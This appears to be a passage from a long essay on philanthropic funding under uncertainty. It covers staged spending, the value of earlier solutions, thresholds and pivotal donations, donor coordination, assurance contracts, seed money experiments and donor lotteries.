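A funder can sometimes find out the cost before starting, and this information is worth more when the decision to start is harder to reverse. In the first example, suppose a perfectly reliable study would show whether the fix costs $10 million or $100 million. A funder who is able to stop would pay up to $5 million for the study, because it has a 50% chance of saving a wasted $10 million. A funder who would have to finish anything they started would pay up to $20 million. This second funder would not attempt the fix without the study, but with it they have a 50% chance of buying 200 units for $10 million, which would produce 40 units elsewhere. The expected gain is 80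 units, as much as $20 million would produce elsewhere.

Spending that has no chance of solving the problem by itself can also be worthwhile if it shows how much more funding is needed. Suppose a $5 million pilot would produce no direct benefit but would reveal whether the rest of the work costs $20 million or $200 million, with equal probability. If the funder continues only when the rest costs $20 million, the expected spending is $15 million and the expected benefit is 100 units, or 6.7 units per million. Without the pilot's information, the funder would have to spend $25 million to find out whether that was enough, which would yield 4 units per million, no better than the alternative.

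Public funders already use this approach. The American small-business research programmes SBIR and STTR normally pay for a feasibility phase first, and fund development only for projects that pass it (*Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, 2026). Companies test drugs in stages for a similar reason. *Optimal Project Management* (Bonatti, Cetemen and Toikka, 2026) cites an estimate, from 2011 to 2020 data, that drugs entering the first phase of human trials had a 7.9% chance of approval. A company that committed in advance to paying for every trial would spend heavily on drugs that earlier results had ruled out.

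Bonatti and colleagues model a project in which the expected amount of remaining work goes up or down as unexpected steps appear. The funder should abandon the project if the remaining work rises above a fixed limit. A funder who can't see how hard the team is working has to pay more to motivate it, and should therefore give up sooner and choose a less ambitious target at the start. A funder applying this stopping rule should use the cost of getting the work done under real contracts, which may be higher than the cost of the work itself.

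### Costs that change while a funder waits

Paying to discover the cost makes less sense if the funder could find out by waiting. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. *Technical uncertainty* is about how much time, effort and material a project will need. It is a reason to start sooner, because only doing the work resolves it. *Input cost uncertainty* is about things such as wages, material prices and regulations. These change whether or not anyone invests, so uncertainty about them is a reason to wait.

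In Pindyck's example of technical uncertainty, a project pays $2.80 when complete. The first phase costs $1 and has a 50% chance of finishing the project. Otherwise, a second phase costing $4 is needed. The expected cost of finishing is $3, so the project appears to lose 20 cents. But an investor who stops if the second phase is needed has an expected profit of 0.5 × $2.80 − $1 = 40 cents.

Pindyck illustrates input cost uncertainty with an investment that costs $3 today and pays $3.20. Next year the cost will be either $2 or $4, with equal probability. Investing now makes 20 cents. Waiting, and investing only if the cost falls, makes 0.5 × ($3.20 − $2) = 60 cents on average. The example assumes that delay doesn't reduce the payoff, whereas people waiting for a vaccine may die in the meantime. Waiting would still be better if the delay reduced the payoff by less than 80 cents, a quarter of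 its value.

Pindyck also gives a rule for projects whose technical uncertainty resolves gradually. If there is no interest, the investor should start, and continue, as long as the expected remaining cost is below

K* = (1 + β²/2) · V

where V is the payoff in money and β measures the uncertainty. If the standard deviation of the cost (roughly, the size of a typical error) is 25% of the expected cost, the investor can accept an expected cost about 6% above the payoff. The margin rises to 20% if the standard deviation is half the expected cost, and to 50% if the two are equal. These margins are modest because the investor learns a little at a time. In the 10-or-100 example, the first $10 million settles the question completely, so the option to stop is worth much more. Pindyck accepts that the margin could be much larger when the early phases of a project resolve most of the uncertainty.

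Input cost uncertainty often has a stronger effect. With 5% interest and a payoff of 10, an investor facing no uncertainty should accept an expected cost of up to about 8.9. If input costs vary by about 20% a year, the limit falls to 4.9, so the payoff must be about twice the expected cost to justify starting.

Pindyck applies the model to American nuclear power stations at the end of 1982, when a kilowatt of capacity was worth about $2,000 and was expected to cost $1,435. Without uncertainty, building would have been worthwhile at a cost of up to $1,550 per kilowatt. Technical uncertainty could have raised that limit to $1,881. But regulations were also changing unpredictably, and if this made costs vary by 20% a year, the limit was below $900. On that assumption, it made sense to halt even stations that were 40% complete, provided that stopping was free and work could resume later.

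Pindyck notes that technical uncertainty may matter more in research, which strengthens the case for starting. But research can also get cheaper while funders wait, because better tools may arrive even if nobody funds work on the problem. Before paying to learn how difficult a problem is, a funder should ask whether other people's work is likely to make it easier soon, and how much harm waiting would do.

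### The value of an earlier solution

So far, the calculations have counted the whole value of a solution as the funder's impact. But if a problem is solvable, someone will probably solve it eventually, so extra money may mainly bring the solution forward. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) offers a simple model of the value of an earlier solution.

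In the simplest version, a problem has only one funder, who can spend a dollar on research this year or invest it and spend it next year. Total research by the end of next year is roughly the same either way, so the only gain from spending now is the chance of a solution one year earlier. If z is total spending so far, the extra dollar raises the chance of success this year by k/z, where k depends on how tractable the problem is. If a year's use of the solution is worth B, then

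value of spending the dollar now = kB/z

Waiting earns interest at rate i on unspent money, so the funder should keep spending until total spending, z, reaches kB/i, where B is the annual benefit. In the log-uniform model, k is p/ln(y/z), where p is the chance of success by the time total spending reaches y. If there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 1,000 times its present level, k is about 1/15. At 3% interest, the funder should then keep spending until the total is about twice the annual benefit.

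Cotton-Barratt points out that the formula closely resembles the three-factor framework, with B for importance, 1/z for neglectedness and k for tractability. Because k contains a logarithm, even a large error in y has little effect on it. Raising y from 1,000 to 10,000 times present spending, for example, lowers k by only a quarter.

Most problems have other funders, who will usually continue whatever a single donor does. Suppose they will spend R dollars in the year when the solution arrives. An extra dollar given today brings the work to the necessary total 1/R of a year sooner, which is worth B/R, where B is the benefit of having the solution one year earlier. It also saves the other funders a dollar at the end, which they can spend on something else. Cotton-Barratt finds the donation's expected value by multiplying these benefits by the chance of a solution in each future year and adding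 up the results.

If other funders' spending grows at a steady rate and doesn't respond to the donation, and the annual benefit grows fast enough to cancel out discounting, the value of the earlier solution is approximately

p·B / (R·ln(y/z))

where R is now the present annual spending. The growth rate has disappeared from the formula. Faster growth makes an early solution more likely, but it also means that each extra dollar saves less time.

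Cotton-Barratt used nuclear fusion as a rough illustration in 2014. The inputs were spending of $5 billion a year, an annual benefit of $1 trillion and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reached 100 times its existing level. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so the estimate is

(0.5 × $1,000 billion) / ($5 billion × 4.6) ≈ $22 of benefit per dollar

We can check this by following one extra dollar through the model. If spending grows by 3% a year, total spending will take about 156 years to reach 100 times its starting level, so a 50% chance of success spread evenly over that period is about 0.32% a year. If success comes this year, the extra dollar brings it forward by one five-billionth of a year, which is worth $200. Multiplying by 0.32% gives 64 cents. This figure falls by about 3% each year as annual spending rises, and the total over all 156 years is about $22.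 The arithmetic is right, but about half of the value comes from the possibility that fusion arrives more than 23 years from now.

For this reason, the estimate depends heavily on how the benefit grows. If a year of fusion power is always worth $1 trillion, and we discount future benefits at 3% a year, the estimate falls to about $11. The money that the donation frees for other uses makes little difference, adding about 9 cents if the other funders would use it 80% as well as the donor.

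The estimate also assumes that fusion could arrive at any moment, and it omits the further multiplier Cotton-Barratt suggests for problems where success isn't yet plausible. Cotton-Barratt expected the model's assumptions to cause errors of perhaps a factor of two or three in most cases, and described the result as a reason for a more careful calculation. The estimate is not precise enough to show that fusion was a better use of money than another problem with an estimated return of $15 per dollar.

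### Trying several approaches to one problem

The stopping rule works well when the funder learns from a failure only that the problem costs more to solve than they have spent so far. But researchers usually have several ways of attacking a problem, and when one fails, they can't tell whether they chose a bad approach or the problem is hard. Wu (2026) models this situation in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*.

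In the model, a researcher pays a cost to think of each new approach, which may be valid or flawed. Only work on a valid approach succeeds, at a random time that tends to come sooner if the problem is easy. The researcher wants a solution as quickly as possible and has a fixed amount of effort to use at each moment.

If the researcher knows how hard the problem is, they should work on each approach up to a fixed limit, then drop it for good. If they don't know, they should sometimes return to an earlier approach. The best policy is then to work on the first approach up to a limit, give a second the same amount of work, and work on both together for a while before paying for a third. The limit rises with each new approach.

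Wu gives an example in which each approach has a 75% chance of being valid, the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and a valid approach succeeds twice as fast on an easy problem. When the first approach reaches its limit without success, the chance that it is valid has fallen to 41%, and the chance that the problem is hard has risen to 60%. After an equal amount of work on the second approach also fails, the chance that the problem is hard rises to 69%. Failure on a hard problem is weaker evidence against an approach, so the chance that the first approach is valid rises slightly, to 43%. The first approach is still no more promising than before, because even a valid approach takes longer on a hard problem. But the value of paying for a new approach has fallen further, so the researcher does better by returning to the old ones.

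The ordinary Gittins index doesn't work here because it scores each option separately, while work on one approach changes what the researcher should believe about the others. The same problem arises for a funder who supports several laboratories working on one disease. If all of them are struggling, the funder has less reason to think any particular laboratory chose badly, and may be right to renew a grant they would have cancelled if the others had been doing well.

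Wu also finds that if hard problems are still solvable, the researcher should never stop looking for new approaches, even if they would not have started on a problem they knew to be hard. After a very long run of failures, the most likely explanation is that every approach so far was flawed. Failures on flawed approaches are not evidence about how hard the problem is, so the researcher's estimate of its difficulty moves back towards their initial one. If hard problems are impossible, however, there is a maximum number of approaches worth trying.

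This argument for perseverance doesn't apply directly to donors. In Wu's model, new ideas are costly and success is worth less the later it comes, but the work itself has no cost. A donor who could achieve 4 units per million elsewhere gives up that benefit with every grant, so a long run of failures may well be a reason to stop.

Researchers and funders may also disagree about when to try something new. In an extension of the model, an investor offers an entrepreneur a share of the value of success but can't see which approaches the entrepreneur is pursuing. The entrepreneur bears the whole cost of new ideas but receives only part of the reward, and so stays with each approach for too long. A team may therefore have tried too few approaches, and a funder who hears only that the project has failed so far may overestimate the problem's difficulty.

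### Working to a deadline

Spending in stages takes time. Suppose solving a problem is worth 200 units, and there are two independent approaches, each of which costs $10 million, takes three years and has a 50% chance of success. Without a deadline, a funder can try one and pay for the other only if the first fails. This gives a 75% chance of success for an expected $15 million, or 10 units per million. If the solution is useless after four years, the funder has to pay for both at once to get the same 75% chance, which raises the cost to $20 million and lowers the return to 7.5 units per million. The second approach now adds only 25 percentage points to the chance of success, or 5 units per million, so it is worth funding only if the money would yield less than that elsewhere.

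A limited budget or a deadline also rules out some stopping points. *Pandora's Knapsack via Simple Policies* (2025) describes a researcher with tasks of uncertain length to finish by the end of the day. Effort spent on a task that runs past the deadline produces nothing. A funder faces the same problem with the fix that costs either $10 million or $30 million. It returns 7.1 units per million for a funder who can afford to finish it, but 2 for one who has only $10 million left. The best next project therefore depends on how much money or time remains, so a ranking made at the start can become wrong as either runs down.

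*On Risk and Time Pressure* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2021) shows how a deadline can change the order of work. In its example, an entrepreneur must reach a milestone before the money runs out. The entrepreneur can pursue an initial idea, which may be fundamentally flawed, or look for an alternative, which would then take more time to develop. If the initial idea looks promising and the deadline is distant, the best plan is to start with it, look for alternatives if it doesn't work, and return to it near the end, when a new alternative would come too late to be useful but the initial idea could still succeed at once.

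The entrepreneur in this model returns to the old idea because time is short, whereas Wu's researcher returns to it after learning from the other failures. Carnehl and Schneider also find that a tighter deadline can lead the entrepreneur to look for alternatives earlier, when there is still time to develop them. An entrepreneur with plenty of time may prefer to gamble on a quick success, which saves effort but lowers the overall chance of reaching the milestone. A funder who cares mainly about whether the problem is solved might therefore set an early review date even if the real deadline is much later.

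Cotton-Barratt's timing model needs a different measure of benefit when there is a deadline. It measures the benefit of an extra dollar by how much sooner the solution arrives, because most discoveries remain useful for years. But if the aim is to decode a message before a battle, a solution that arrives a day after it is worth nothing. The value of an extra dollar is then the increase in the chance of success by the deadline, multiplied by the full value of success. Some people think making advanced AI safe is a problem with such a deadline.

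When the deadline is uncertain, donors should give extra weight to the possibility that it is early. Suppose total spending on a problem will reach $20 billion if the deadline is early and $80 billion if it is late, and returns are logarithmic. A dollar that produces results before the early date raises the chance of success four times as much if the deadline is early, because less other money will have been spent. If the two dates are equally likely and success is worth the same in both cases, 80% of the dollar's expected value comes from the early case. A project that produces results only after the early date loses that 80%, so it would have to be five times as effective in the late case to be equally worthwhile.

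## When reaching the minimum depends on other donors

A donor can know exactly what a project will cost and still not know whether a donation will help complete it, because that depends on how much other people give. Suppose a town needs $10 million by the end of the year to build a hospital that would save 100 lives. If it raises less, it will build nothing and the money will go on architects' fees. If it raises more, the surplus will do no good. A donation of $1,000 makes a difference only if everyone else gives at least $9,999,000 but less than $10 million. A donation that carries the total across a threshold is *pivotal*.

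Let V be the value of the hospital, T its cost, and g(T) the probability per dollar that other people's donations stop right at T. For a small donation,

expected marginal value = V·g(T)

This formula has the same form as the one for a problem of unknown cost, because in both cases the donor is unsure how far the total will be from the threshold. It makes no difference whether that uncertainty comes from the problem's cost or from how much other donors will give.

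If other people are equally likely to give any amount from $5 million to $15 million, a $1,000 donation has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being pivotal. Its expected value is 0.01 lives, or 10 lives per million dollars, the same as the hospital's average. If the range is $9 million to $11 million, the chance rises to 1 in 2,000 and the expected value rises to 50 lives per million dollars. If other people are certain to give less than $8 million, or more than $11 million, the donation is worth nothing.

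### Chickens and T-shirts

Philosophers have argued about the same problem in a different setting. A factory farm doesn't change its output because one shopper stops buying chicken, so it seems that one shopper's decision can't spare any chickens. Peter Singer, Alastair Norcross and Shelly Kagan have each replied that it can, on average. Kagan imagines a butcher who orders in batches. If every Tth purchase triggers an order for another T chickens, a shopper who has no idea how far through the batch the butcher is has a 1-in-T chance of triggering the next order. The expected effect of a purchase is

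(1/T) × T = 1 chicken

whatever the size of the batch. Norcross makes the same point about giving up chicken altogether. Suppose an average person eats 25 chickens a year, and the industry responds only when another 10,000 people stop, by raising 250,000 fewer birds. Each new vegetarian has a 1-in-10,000 chance of sparing 250,000 chickens, which averages out at 25.

The equivalent for donors is a charity that opens a clinic each time it raises another $1 million. If each clinic saves 10 lives, a $1,000 donation has a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving 10 lives. In expectation, that is 10 lives per million dollars, the same as the charity's average. If Kagan's reasoning always worked, small donors could ignore such thresholds and use the average.

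Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, shows that buying one more item doesn't always raise expected production by one item. In his example, a man prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month. He has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000, and a neighbour burns the rest as fuel. If he ever sells more than 18,000 in a month, he will print 25,000 the next month. A customer could therefore cause him to print 5,000 extra shirts, but only by making the 18,001st purchase. The chance of that would have to be 1 in 5,000 for the expected effect to be one extra shirt, and it is far lower. If sales follow a bell curve and fall between 14,000 and 16,000 in 95% of months, one purchase adds about a ten-millionth of a shirt on average.

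Budolfson thinks real supply chains are similar. Supermarkets sell out-of-date meat to dog food plants. Many ranchers raise as many cattle as they can afford, and feed them less when conditions turn bad. These *buffers* absorb small changes in demand before they reach the farm. Budolfson argues that even small buffers are enough if they are reliable, because shoppers can then be confident that they are nowhere near a threshold.

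In the T-shirt example, the paper shirts fall apart after a month, so a surplus never carries over, but many charities can save what they don't spend. If a charity raises about $15 million a year and needs $18 million in hand to open a second hospital, a donation that has no effect this year may help pay for the hospital next year. The T-shirt example better fits a campaign with a deadline, such as the town's hospital appeal.

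### The reply from market data

*Counting Your Chickens* (Isaacs, Lerner and Russell, 2022) accepts that Kagan's argument is invalid as a general rule, but denies that actual shoppers are in the T-shirt buyer's position. It begins with large changes in demand, which economists can measure. One estimate is that if shoppers bought a million more chickens, farms would raise about 760,000 more, or 0.76 for each extra chicken bought. The figure is below 1 because extra demand raises the price, which leads other people to buy less.

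The effect of a million purchases is the sum of their individual effects, so the average effect is 0.76 chickens per purchase. One purchase can have almost no effect only if some of the others have a much larger one. Isaacs and colleagues think this is usually implausible. A million extra purchases, scattered across the United States over a week, would be fewer than three per supermarket, and the average supermarket sells the meat of more than a thousand chickens a week. It would be strange if those few sales, mostly in distant shops, greatly changed the effect of buying one chicken here. They use the term *parity* for the assumption that such sales don't greatly change it.

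Their second argument doesn't depend on parity. Suppose production rises in a few huge jumps, but a shopper knows only that other people will buy between 9 billion and 10 billion chickens this year, with every number equally likely. The expected effect of one more purchase is the average effect of the billion purchases in that range. Those effects add up to the total rise in production over the range, however unevenly it is distributed. The expected effect is therefore that total rise divided by a billion, which is the average effect per chicken of a large change in purchases.

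Isaacs and colleagues also prove a version for other probability distributions:

effect of one purchase ≥ average effect of N purchases − b·t

Here t is roughly the chance that the total falls in the most likely range of width N, and b is the largest average effect that N extra purchases could have. For example, they assume a bell curve centred on 9.6 billion chickens, with a standard deviation of 10 million. For N = 1 million, t is about 0.04. If b is 2, one purchase adds at least 0.76 − 2 × 0.04 = 0.68 chickens.

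This also answers the worry that small changes get lost in a supply chain. Suppose only 10% of shops' changed orders reach the wholesaler, and only 10% of the wholesaler's changed orders reach the farm. One purchase then has 1% of the effect it would otherwise have, but so do a million purchases together. Since a million purchases do have a large effect, the losses can't be that severe. Waste doesn't necessarily weaken the effect either. A shop that always orders a thousand more chickens than it expects to sell will still order one more when its expected sales rise by one.

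Hedden argues in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* that buffers move thresholds further apart rather than removing them, so production changes less often but may change by more each time. The expected effect would vanish only if a shopper knew roughly where the thresholds are and roughly how much other people will buy. Budolfson supplies both facts for the T-shirts, but even experts don't have them for the world's chicken farms. Hedden adds that a rancher who ignores a fall in profits this year may have less money for cattle next year, or may leave the business.

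The market data make the reply persuasive for chicken, but Hedden accepts that it has limits. Opinion polls can show voters that an election won't be close, so one vote has very little chance of deciding it. The reply can also fail for buyers who don't know the sales or the thresholds, if the seller deliberately keeps sales away from the thresholds, as the T-shirt printer might. Expected value fails completely in some infinite cases. If disaster occurs only when infinitely many people press a switch, no single person can make the difference.

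Some cases may also have no threshold. Some outcomes are so different in kind that neither is better, yet they are not exactly equal. A series of small changes could then make things worse overall, even though no single change did. Hedden argues that, under a suitable rule for choosing between such outcomes, people should still usually do their part.

### When a small donation is worth the average

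To apply the chicken argument to donations, we first need to know whether a large donation increases what a charity spends. It may not, because of the hidden zero problem. The 0.76 figure for chicken also has no single equivalent for donations. If a large donation does increase spending, we can then ask whether one small donation is as likely to be pivotal as another, and how much the donor knows about the total.

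Consider again the charity that opens a clinic for each $1 million it raises, with an average value of 10 lives per million. Suppose other people's donations follow a bell curve. The table shows what a small extra donation is worth, in expected lives saved per million dollars:

| Standard deviation of other people's total | Expected total is halfway between two thresholds | Expected total is exactly at a threshold |
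|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Almost 0 | 40 |
| $200,000 | 1.8 | 20 |
| $300,000 | 6.6 | 13 |
| $500,000 | 9.9 | 10 |

With a standard deviation of $100,000, the donor knows the total so well that the donation is worth either nothing or four times the average. With a standard deviation of $500,000, half the distance between thresholds, the donation is worth about the average whatever the expected total is. Marginal and average value are therefore about equal when the uncertainty about the total is large compared with the gap between thresholds. When the uncertainty is small, a donation is worth very little if the expected total is far from a threshold and more than the average if it is close to one.

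The relevant average is the number of lives saved per million dollars across the range of totals that other people might give. For the clinics, this is always 10, because each extra million saves another 10 lives. The town, however, needs only one hospital. If other people might give anything from nothing to $40 million, they will probably give more than enough without an extra donation, so it saves only 2.5 lives per million on average, a quarter of the hospital's usual figure. Wider uncertainty about what others will give brings a donation's value closer to the usual average only if there are more thresholds to cross.

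Donors often know much more than shoppers. A fundraising page may show the target, the total so far and the days left. If a $10 million appeal has raised $2 million and closes tomorrow, a $1,000 donation will almost certainly achieve nothing. Budolfson's objection is therefore stronger for donors to a single campaign than for people buying chicken. It is weaker for donors to a large field such as global health, where hundreds of organisations may be close to thresholds that no donor can see.

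Fundraisers also choose their targets. A T-shirt printer might set a threshold far from expected sales, but a charity has a reason to set a target it can only just reach. This makes a small donation more likely to decide whether the target is met, unless a wealthy donor would cover any shortfall.

### Two donors and two projects

Small donors may be able to cross a threshold together when none of them could do so alone. Dietz (2019), in *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations*, imagines two donors who can each give to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to very poor people, or to a campaign to remove restrictions on immigration. Each donation to GiveDirectly lifts one person out of poverty. The campaign lifts millions out of poverty if it receives both donations, and achieves nothing with one:

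| | Other donor gives to GiveDirectly | Other donor gives to the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| **You give to GiveDirectly** | 2 people | 1 person |
| **You give to the campaign** | 1 person | Millions of people |

If both give to GiveDirectly, neither can do more good by switching alone, but together they could do much more. Dietz concludes that effective altruism is incomplete, because it tells individuals to do the most good they can but neglects what they ought to do as a group. As a practical remedy, he suggests *team reasoning*, in which a person works out the best plan for the group and does their part. They can still check that the others are likely to do theirs.

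Broi doubts that donors need an extra principle. If each donor knows that the other understands the choice and shares the same aim, each can expect the other to support the campaign, and ordinary reasoning about consequences gives the right answer. If they don't know this, a careful team reasoner wouldn't rely on the other donor either. Real donors can also talk to each other, and will often do more good by arranging a joint donation than by giving separately right away.

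Expected value supports Broi here. If the campaign would help a million people, giving to it does more good on average as long as the other donor has more than a one-in-a-million chance of joining. A donor who chooses GiveDirectly must therefore be almost certain that the other will too. Coordination is harder in larger groups. If a project needs ten donors and each of the other nine has a 90% chance of joining, the chance that all nine will join is 39%. If each has a 50% chance, the chance that all nine will join falls to 1 in 512.

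Dietz acknowledges that a real case is hard to find. He suggests that effective altruists might have done more good by saving the $25 million they had given through one pledge organisation and spending it on the 2016 political campaigns. But he notes that Hillary Clinton lost the US presidential election despite outspending Donald Trump by about $370 million.

### Easy gains and systemic change

Broi thinks Dietz has noticed a real problem but misidentified where it lies. In Broi's version of the game, two donors choose between a systemic project, A, and an easier one, B. Together they produce 2 units of good if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0.6 if they choose differently. A produces nothing unless both donate to it, while B has diminishing returns, since the first donation produces 0.6 and the second 0.4.

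A donor should choose A if the chance that the other donor will too is above 2 in 9, or about 22%. Broi worries that donors who assume diminishing returns, and so fund the easiest gains first, may never make this calculation. They will also tend to spend money as it arrives instead of saving it for something larger.

Easy gains may even make systemic change more expensive. Broi cites the argument that when a charity provides a service in place of the state, the people most likely to demand better public services move to the charity and stop pressing the government. Some animal advocates similarly argue that small welfare reforms draw attention away from ending the use of animals. If so, a funder can't assess the two strategies separately, and has to subtract the harm to systemic change from the value of the easy gains.

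Broi presents this as a possible weakness and doesn't claim that effective altruists have missed a particular opportunity. The weakness would matter little if suitable systemic projects were very rare, or if grantmakers didn't follow the easy-gains rule in practice. The objection is strongest against funders who rank projects by what one more grant would achieve and never discuss larger sums with other funders.

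*Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?* (Freiman 2025) defends individual donors with the example of a lake in which hundreds of children are drowning. A volunteer can help build a fence around the lake or work as a lifeguard. The fence would save more children in total, but either there will be too few builders even if the volunteer helps, or there will be enough without the volunteer. As a lifeguard, the volunteer would save several children, and Freiman thinks it would be wrong to choose the fence.

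That is correct for the case as described, because the case rules out any chance that one more volunteer would make the difference. But a volunteer who didn't know how many builders would turn up might have a 2% chance of completing a fence that would save 300 children. Helping to build it would save 6 children on average, possibly more than a lifeguard would. Freiman's example gives us reason to doubt that a collective effort is worth joining simply because it is collective, but it can't show whether political campaigns are worth funding. For that, we need to estimate the chance that more money will change the outcome.

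Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024) argue in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits* that fairness and virtue give us at most weak reasons to contribute to a collective effort when our own contribution makes no difference. In an example they take from the philosopher Julia Nefsky, three people try to feed two starving hikers from a vending machine. Food bars cost $4 each and the machine gives no change. One person has $5, another has $10 and the third has 25 cents. The first two can buy three bars between them, and adding the 25 cents wouldn't buy a fourth. The third person has little reason to put the coin in, however much they want to take part. Nye and colleagues conclude that our reasons to join any collective effort should be proportional to the expected benefit of our own contribution.

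### Refundable pledges

Donors can reduce the risk of giving alone by using an *assurance contract*, in which people pledge money towards a target and pay only if total pledges reach it by a deadline. If both donors in Broi's game pledge to A, they produce 2 units. If only one does, that donor's money is still available for B, and they produce 1 unit between them. A failed pledge only delays the donation, so the donor no longer has to estimate the chance that the other will join.

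But a refund doesn't remove the temptation to leave the job to others. If a campaign needs 2,000 pledges and seems likely to receive 2,100, each donor may reasonably prefer to give elsewhere, but if too many do, the campaign fails. The organisers also need to know the threshold. If they set the target too low, they will spend the pledges without solving the problem, and if too high, they may return money that would have been enough.

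Freiman suggests a *dominant assurance contract*, which pays donors a bonus if the campaign fails. In his example, each donor pledges $5,000 towards a $10 million political reform. If the total falls short, donors get their money back plus $200, and can then give $5,200 to GiveDirectly. People who expect the campaign to fail therefore have a reason to pledge, and their pledges make failure less likely. Freiman argues that this solves Dietz's problem without team reasoning.

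If the campaign falls one short of the 2,000 pledges it needs, the organisers must pay 1,999 bonuses, nearly $400,000 in total. If they would otherwise have given that money to GiveDirectly themselves, the bonus changes who makes the donation but doesn't add any good. A bonus should therefore attract people who care about having the money more than it attracts donors who care only about the total good done. For those donors, most of the incentive to pledge comes from the refund.

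### Seed money

Fundraisers often collect large gifts privately before they launch a public appeal. *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* (List and Lucking-Reiley, 2002) cites a fundraising manual that advises waiting until 40% to 50% of the goal is pledged. The economist James Andreoni has explained how this *seed money* can help a campaign reach a threshold.

Suppose a project costs $3,000 and no donor would give more than $1,200. If each donor expects the others to give nothing, each gives nothing too, because none of them would complete the project alone. The project then fails, as they expected, even if they all want it to succeed. Seed money of $2,000 would leave only $1,000 to raise. A donor willing to give $1,200 would then cover the rest alone if necessary, so the project could no longer fail just because everyone expects it to.

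List and Lucking-Reiley tested seed money and refunds in a real campaign for an environmental policy centre at the University of Central Florida. They wrote to 3,000 households with incomes above $70,000 that had given to charity before. They split these at random into six groups of 500 and asked each group to help buy a different $3,000 computer. The letters differed only in how much seed money the centre already had and whether it would refund donations if the group missed its target. If a group without a refund offer missed its target, the centre would spend the money on other running costs.

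| Seed money | Refund offered | Amount still needed | Number of gifts | Average gift | Total raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | $2,700 | 17 | $11.88 | $202 |
| 10% | Yes | $2,700 | 20 | $18.95 | $379 |
| 33% | No | $2,000 | 33 | $24.39 | $805 |
| 33% | Yes | $2,000 | 31 | $27.84 | $863 |
| 67% | No | $1,000 | 42 | $35.36 | $1,485 |
| 67% | Yes | $1,000 | 40 | $44.38 | $1,775 |

The groups with 67% seed money gave 5.6 times as much as the groups with 10%. More people gave, and their gifts were larger. The number of people who gave more than $20 rose from 13 at the lowest level of seed money to 69 at the highest. The refund raised total donations by 21% because people gave larger gifts, not because more people gave. Several earlier laboratory experiments also found that refunds increase contributions.

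Only the two groups with 67% seed money reached their targets. Without a refund, raising the seed money from $300 to $2,000 brought in an extra $1,283 from the public, about 75 cents for each extra dollar. A donor deciding whether to provide seed money should count both these extra gifts and the value of completing the project. But if people would otherwise have given the money to another good charity, the overall benefit is smaller than the campaign's gain.

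The experiment also doesn't show that the threshold itself caused the increase. A large early gift may reassure people that someone has checked the project. Households in the group with the lowest seed money risked less than donors to a true all-or-nothing project, because the centre could use their gifts even if it couldn't buy the computer.

### Donor lotteries

Pledges and seed money work only if donors agree on a project, but donors in a donor lottery just have to agree to let the winner choose one. Each donor's chance of winning is proportional to their contribution. Someone who puts $10,000 into a $1 million pool has a 1% chance of directing the whole $1 million, so they still direct $10,000 on average.

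Suppose 100 donors have $10,000 each. A project that costs $1 million would save 20 lives, and a health programme saves 5 lives per million dollars at any scale. The donors would save 5 lives in total by giving separately to the health programme, but 20 if they pooled their money in a lottery and the winner funded the project. Each donor's 1% chance of winning saves 0.2 lives in expectation, compared with 0.05 from giving alone.

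The donors can have very different values, with one caring most about animals and another about global health, but each has the same chance of directing the whole sum. The winner directs money that would otherwise have gone to causes the other donors chose, so joining doesn't reduce a donor's influence on average. The winner also has a good reason to research the decision carefully. Forty hours of research may not be worthwhile for a $10,000 donation, but it may be for $1 million, and only one of the 100 donors has to do it.

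The lottery has no advantage over separate donations if the best available options have constant returns and need no research. It may do worse if the pool is large enough to exhaust the best opportunities. And a pool of $1 million doesn't help reach a $10 billion threshold unless other donors are likely to supply the rest.

### Known and unknown thresholds in experiments

Pledges and seed money are easiest to arrange when everyone knows how much the group needs. Economists have tested what happens when people don't know the amount, usually in experiments where players contribute to prevent a shared loss.

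Suppose ten players can each contribute up to $20, and each loses $30 if the total falls below a threshold. If everyone knows the threshold is $100, they can avoid the loss by agreeing to give $10 each. A player who then gives $1 less saves $1 but loses $30, so nobody wants to break the agreement. They could still fail if they all expect each other to give nothing, as in Dietz's game, but they have a good reason to coordinate.

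Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from $50 to $150. When the total is within this range, another $1 reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth 30 cents to the player who gives it, so a player who cares only about their own money will keep the dollar. But it is worth $3 to the group. This is a *prisoners' dilemma*, in which each player gains by holding back although all would be better off if everyone contributed.

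In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found the same contrast in an experiment modelled on climate negotiations. When players knew where the dangerous threshold was, they were almost certain to cooperate enough to avoid it. Uncertainty about how much damage crossing it would cause made little difference, but uncertainty about its location turned the game back into a prisoners' dilemma, and cooperation broke down.

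A small amount of uncertainty need not have this effect. If the threshold in the ten-player example lies between $90 and $110, each extra dollar reduces the chance of disaster by five percentage points. That is worth $1.50 to the person who gives it, so even a selfish player gains by contributing. The dividing line is a range of $30, at which a dollar's private benefit equals its cost. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted such a line and tested it in the laboratory. As they expected, behaviour was highly sensitive to uncertainty near the line, and collective action succeeded below it but failed above it.

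An unknown cost can make a small donation more valuable, as discussed earlier, but it discouraged contributions in these experiments because the players were paying for a benefit that mostly went to other people. A donor who counts everyone's losses equally would contribute in the uncertain version of the game, since each $1 prevents an average of $3 in losses. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore discourages governments that consider only their own citizens more than it discourages donors who want to do the most good overall. The experiments still matter to donors who rely on governments to provide most of the money.

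Other experiments have found that players contribute more with an uncertain threshold than with none. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group succeeded when the players knew the threshold. Groups generally did worse when they knew only the probabilities of different thresholds, and worst when they didn't know the probabilities either. But they coped better with the uncertainty when players signalled early that they were willing to contribute and share the cost fairly. A public commitment by the first few funders may therefore help even when nobody knows how much money will be needed.

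## What more money buys in climate mitigation

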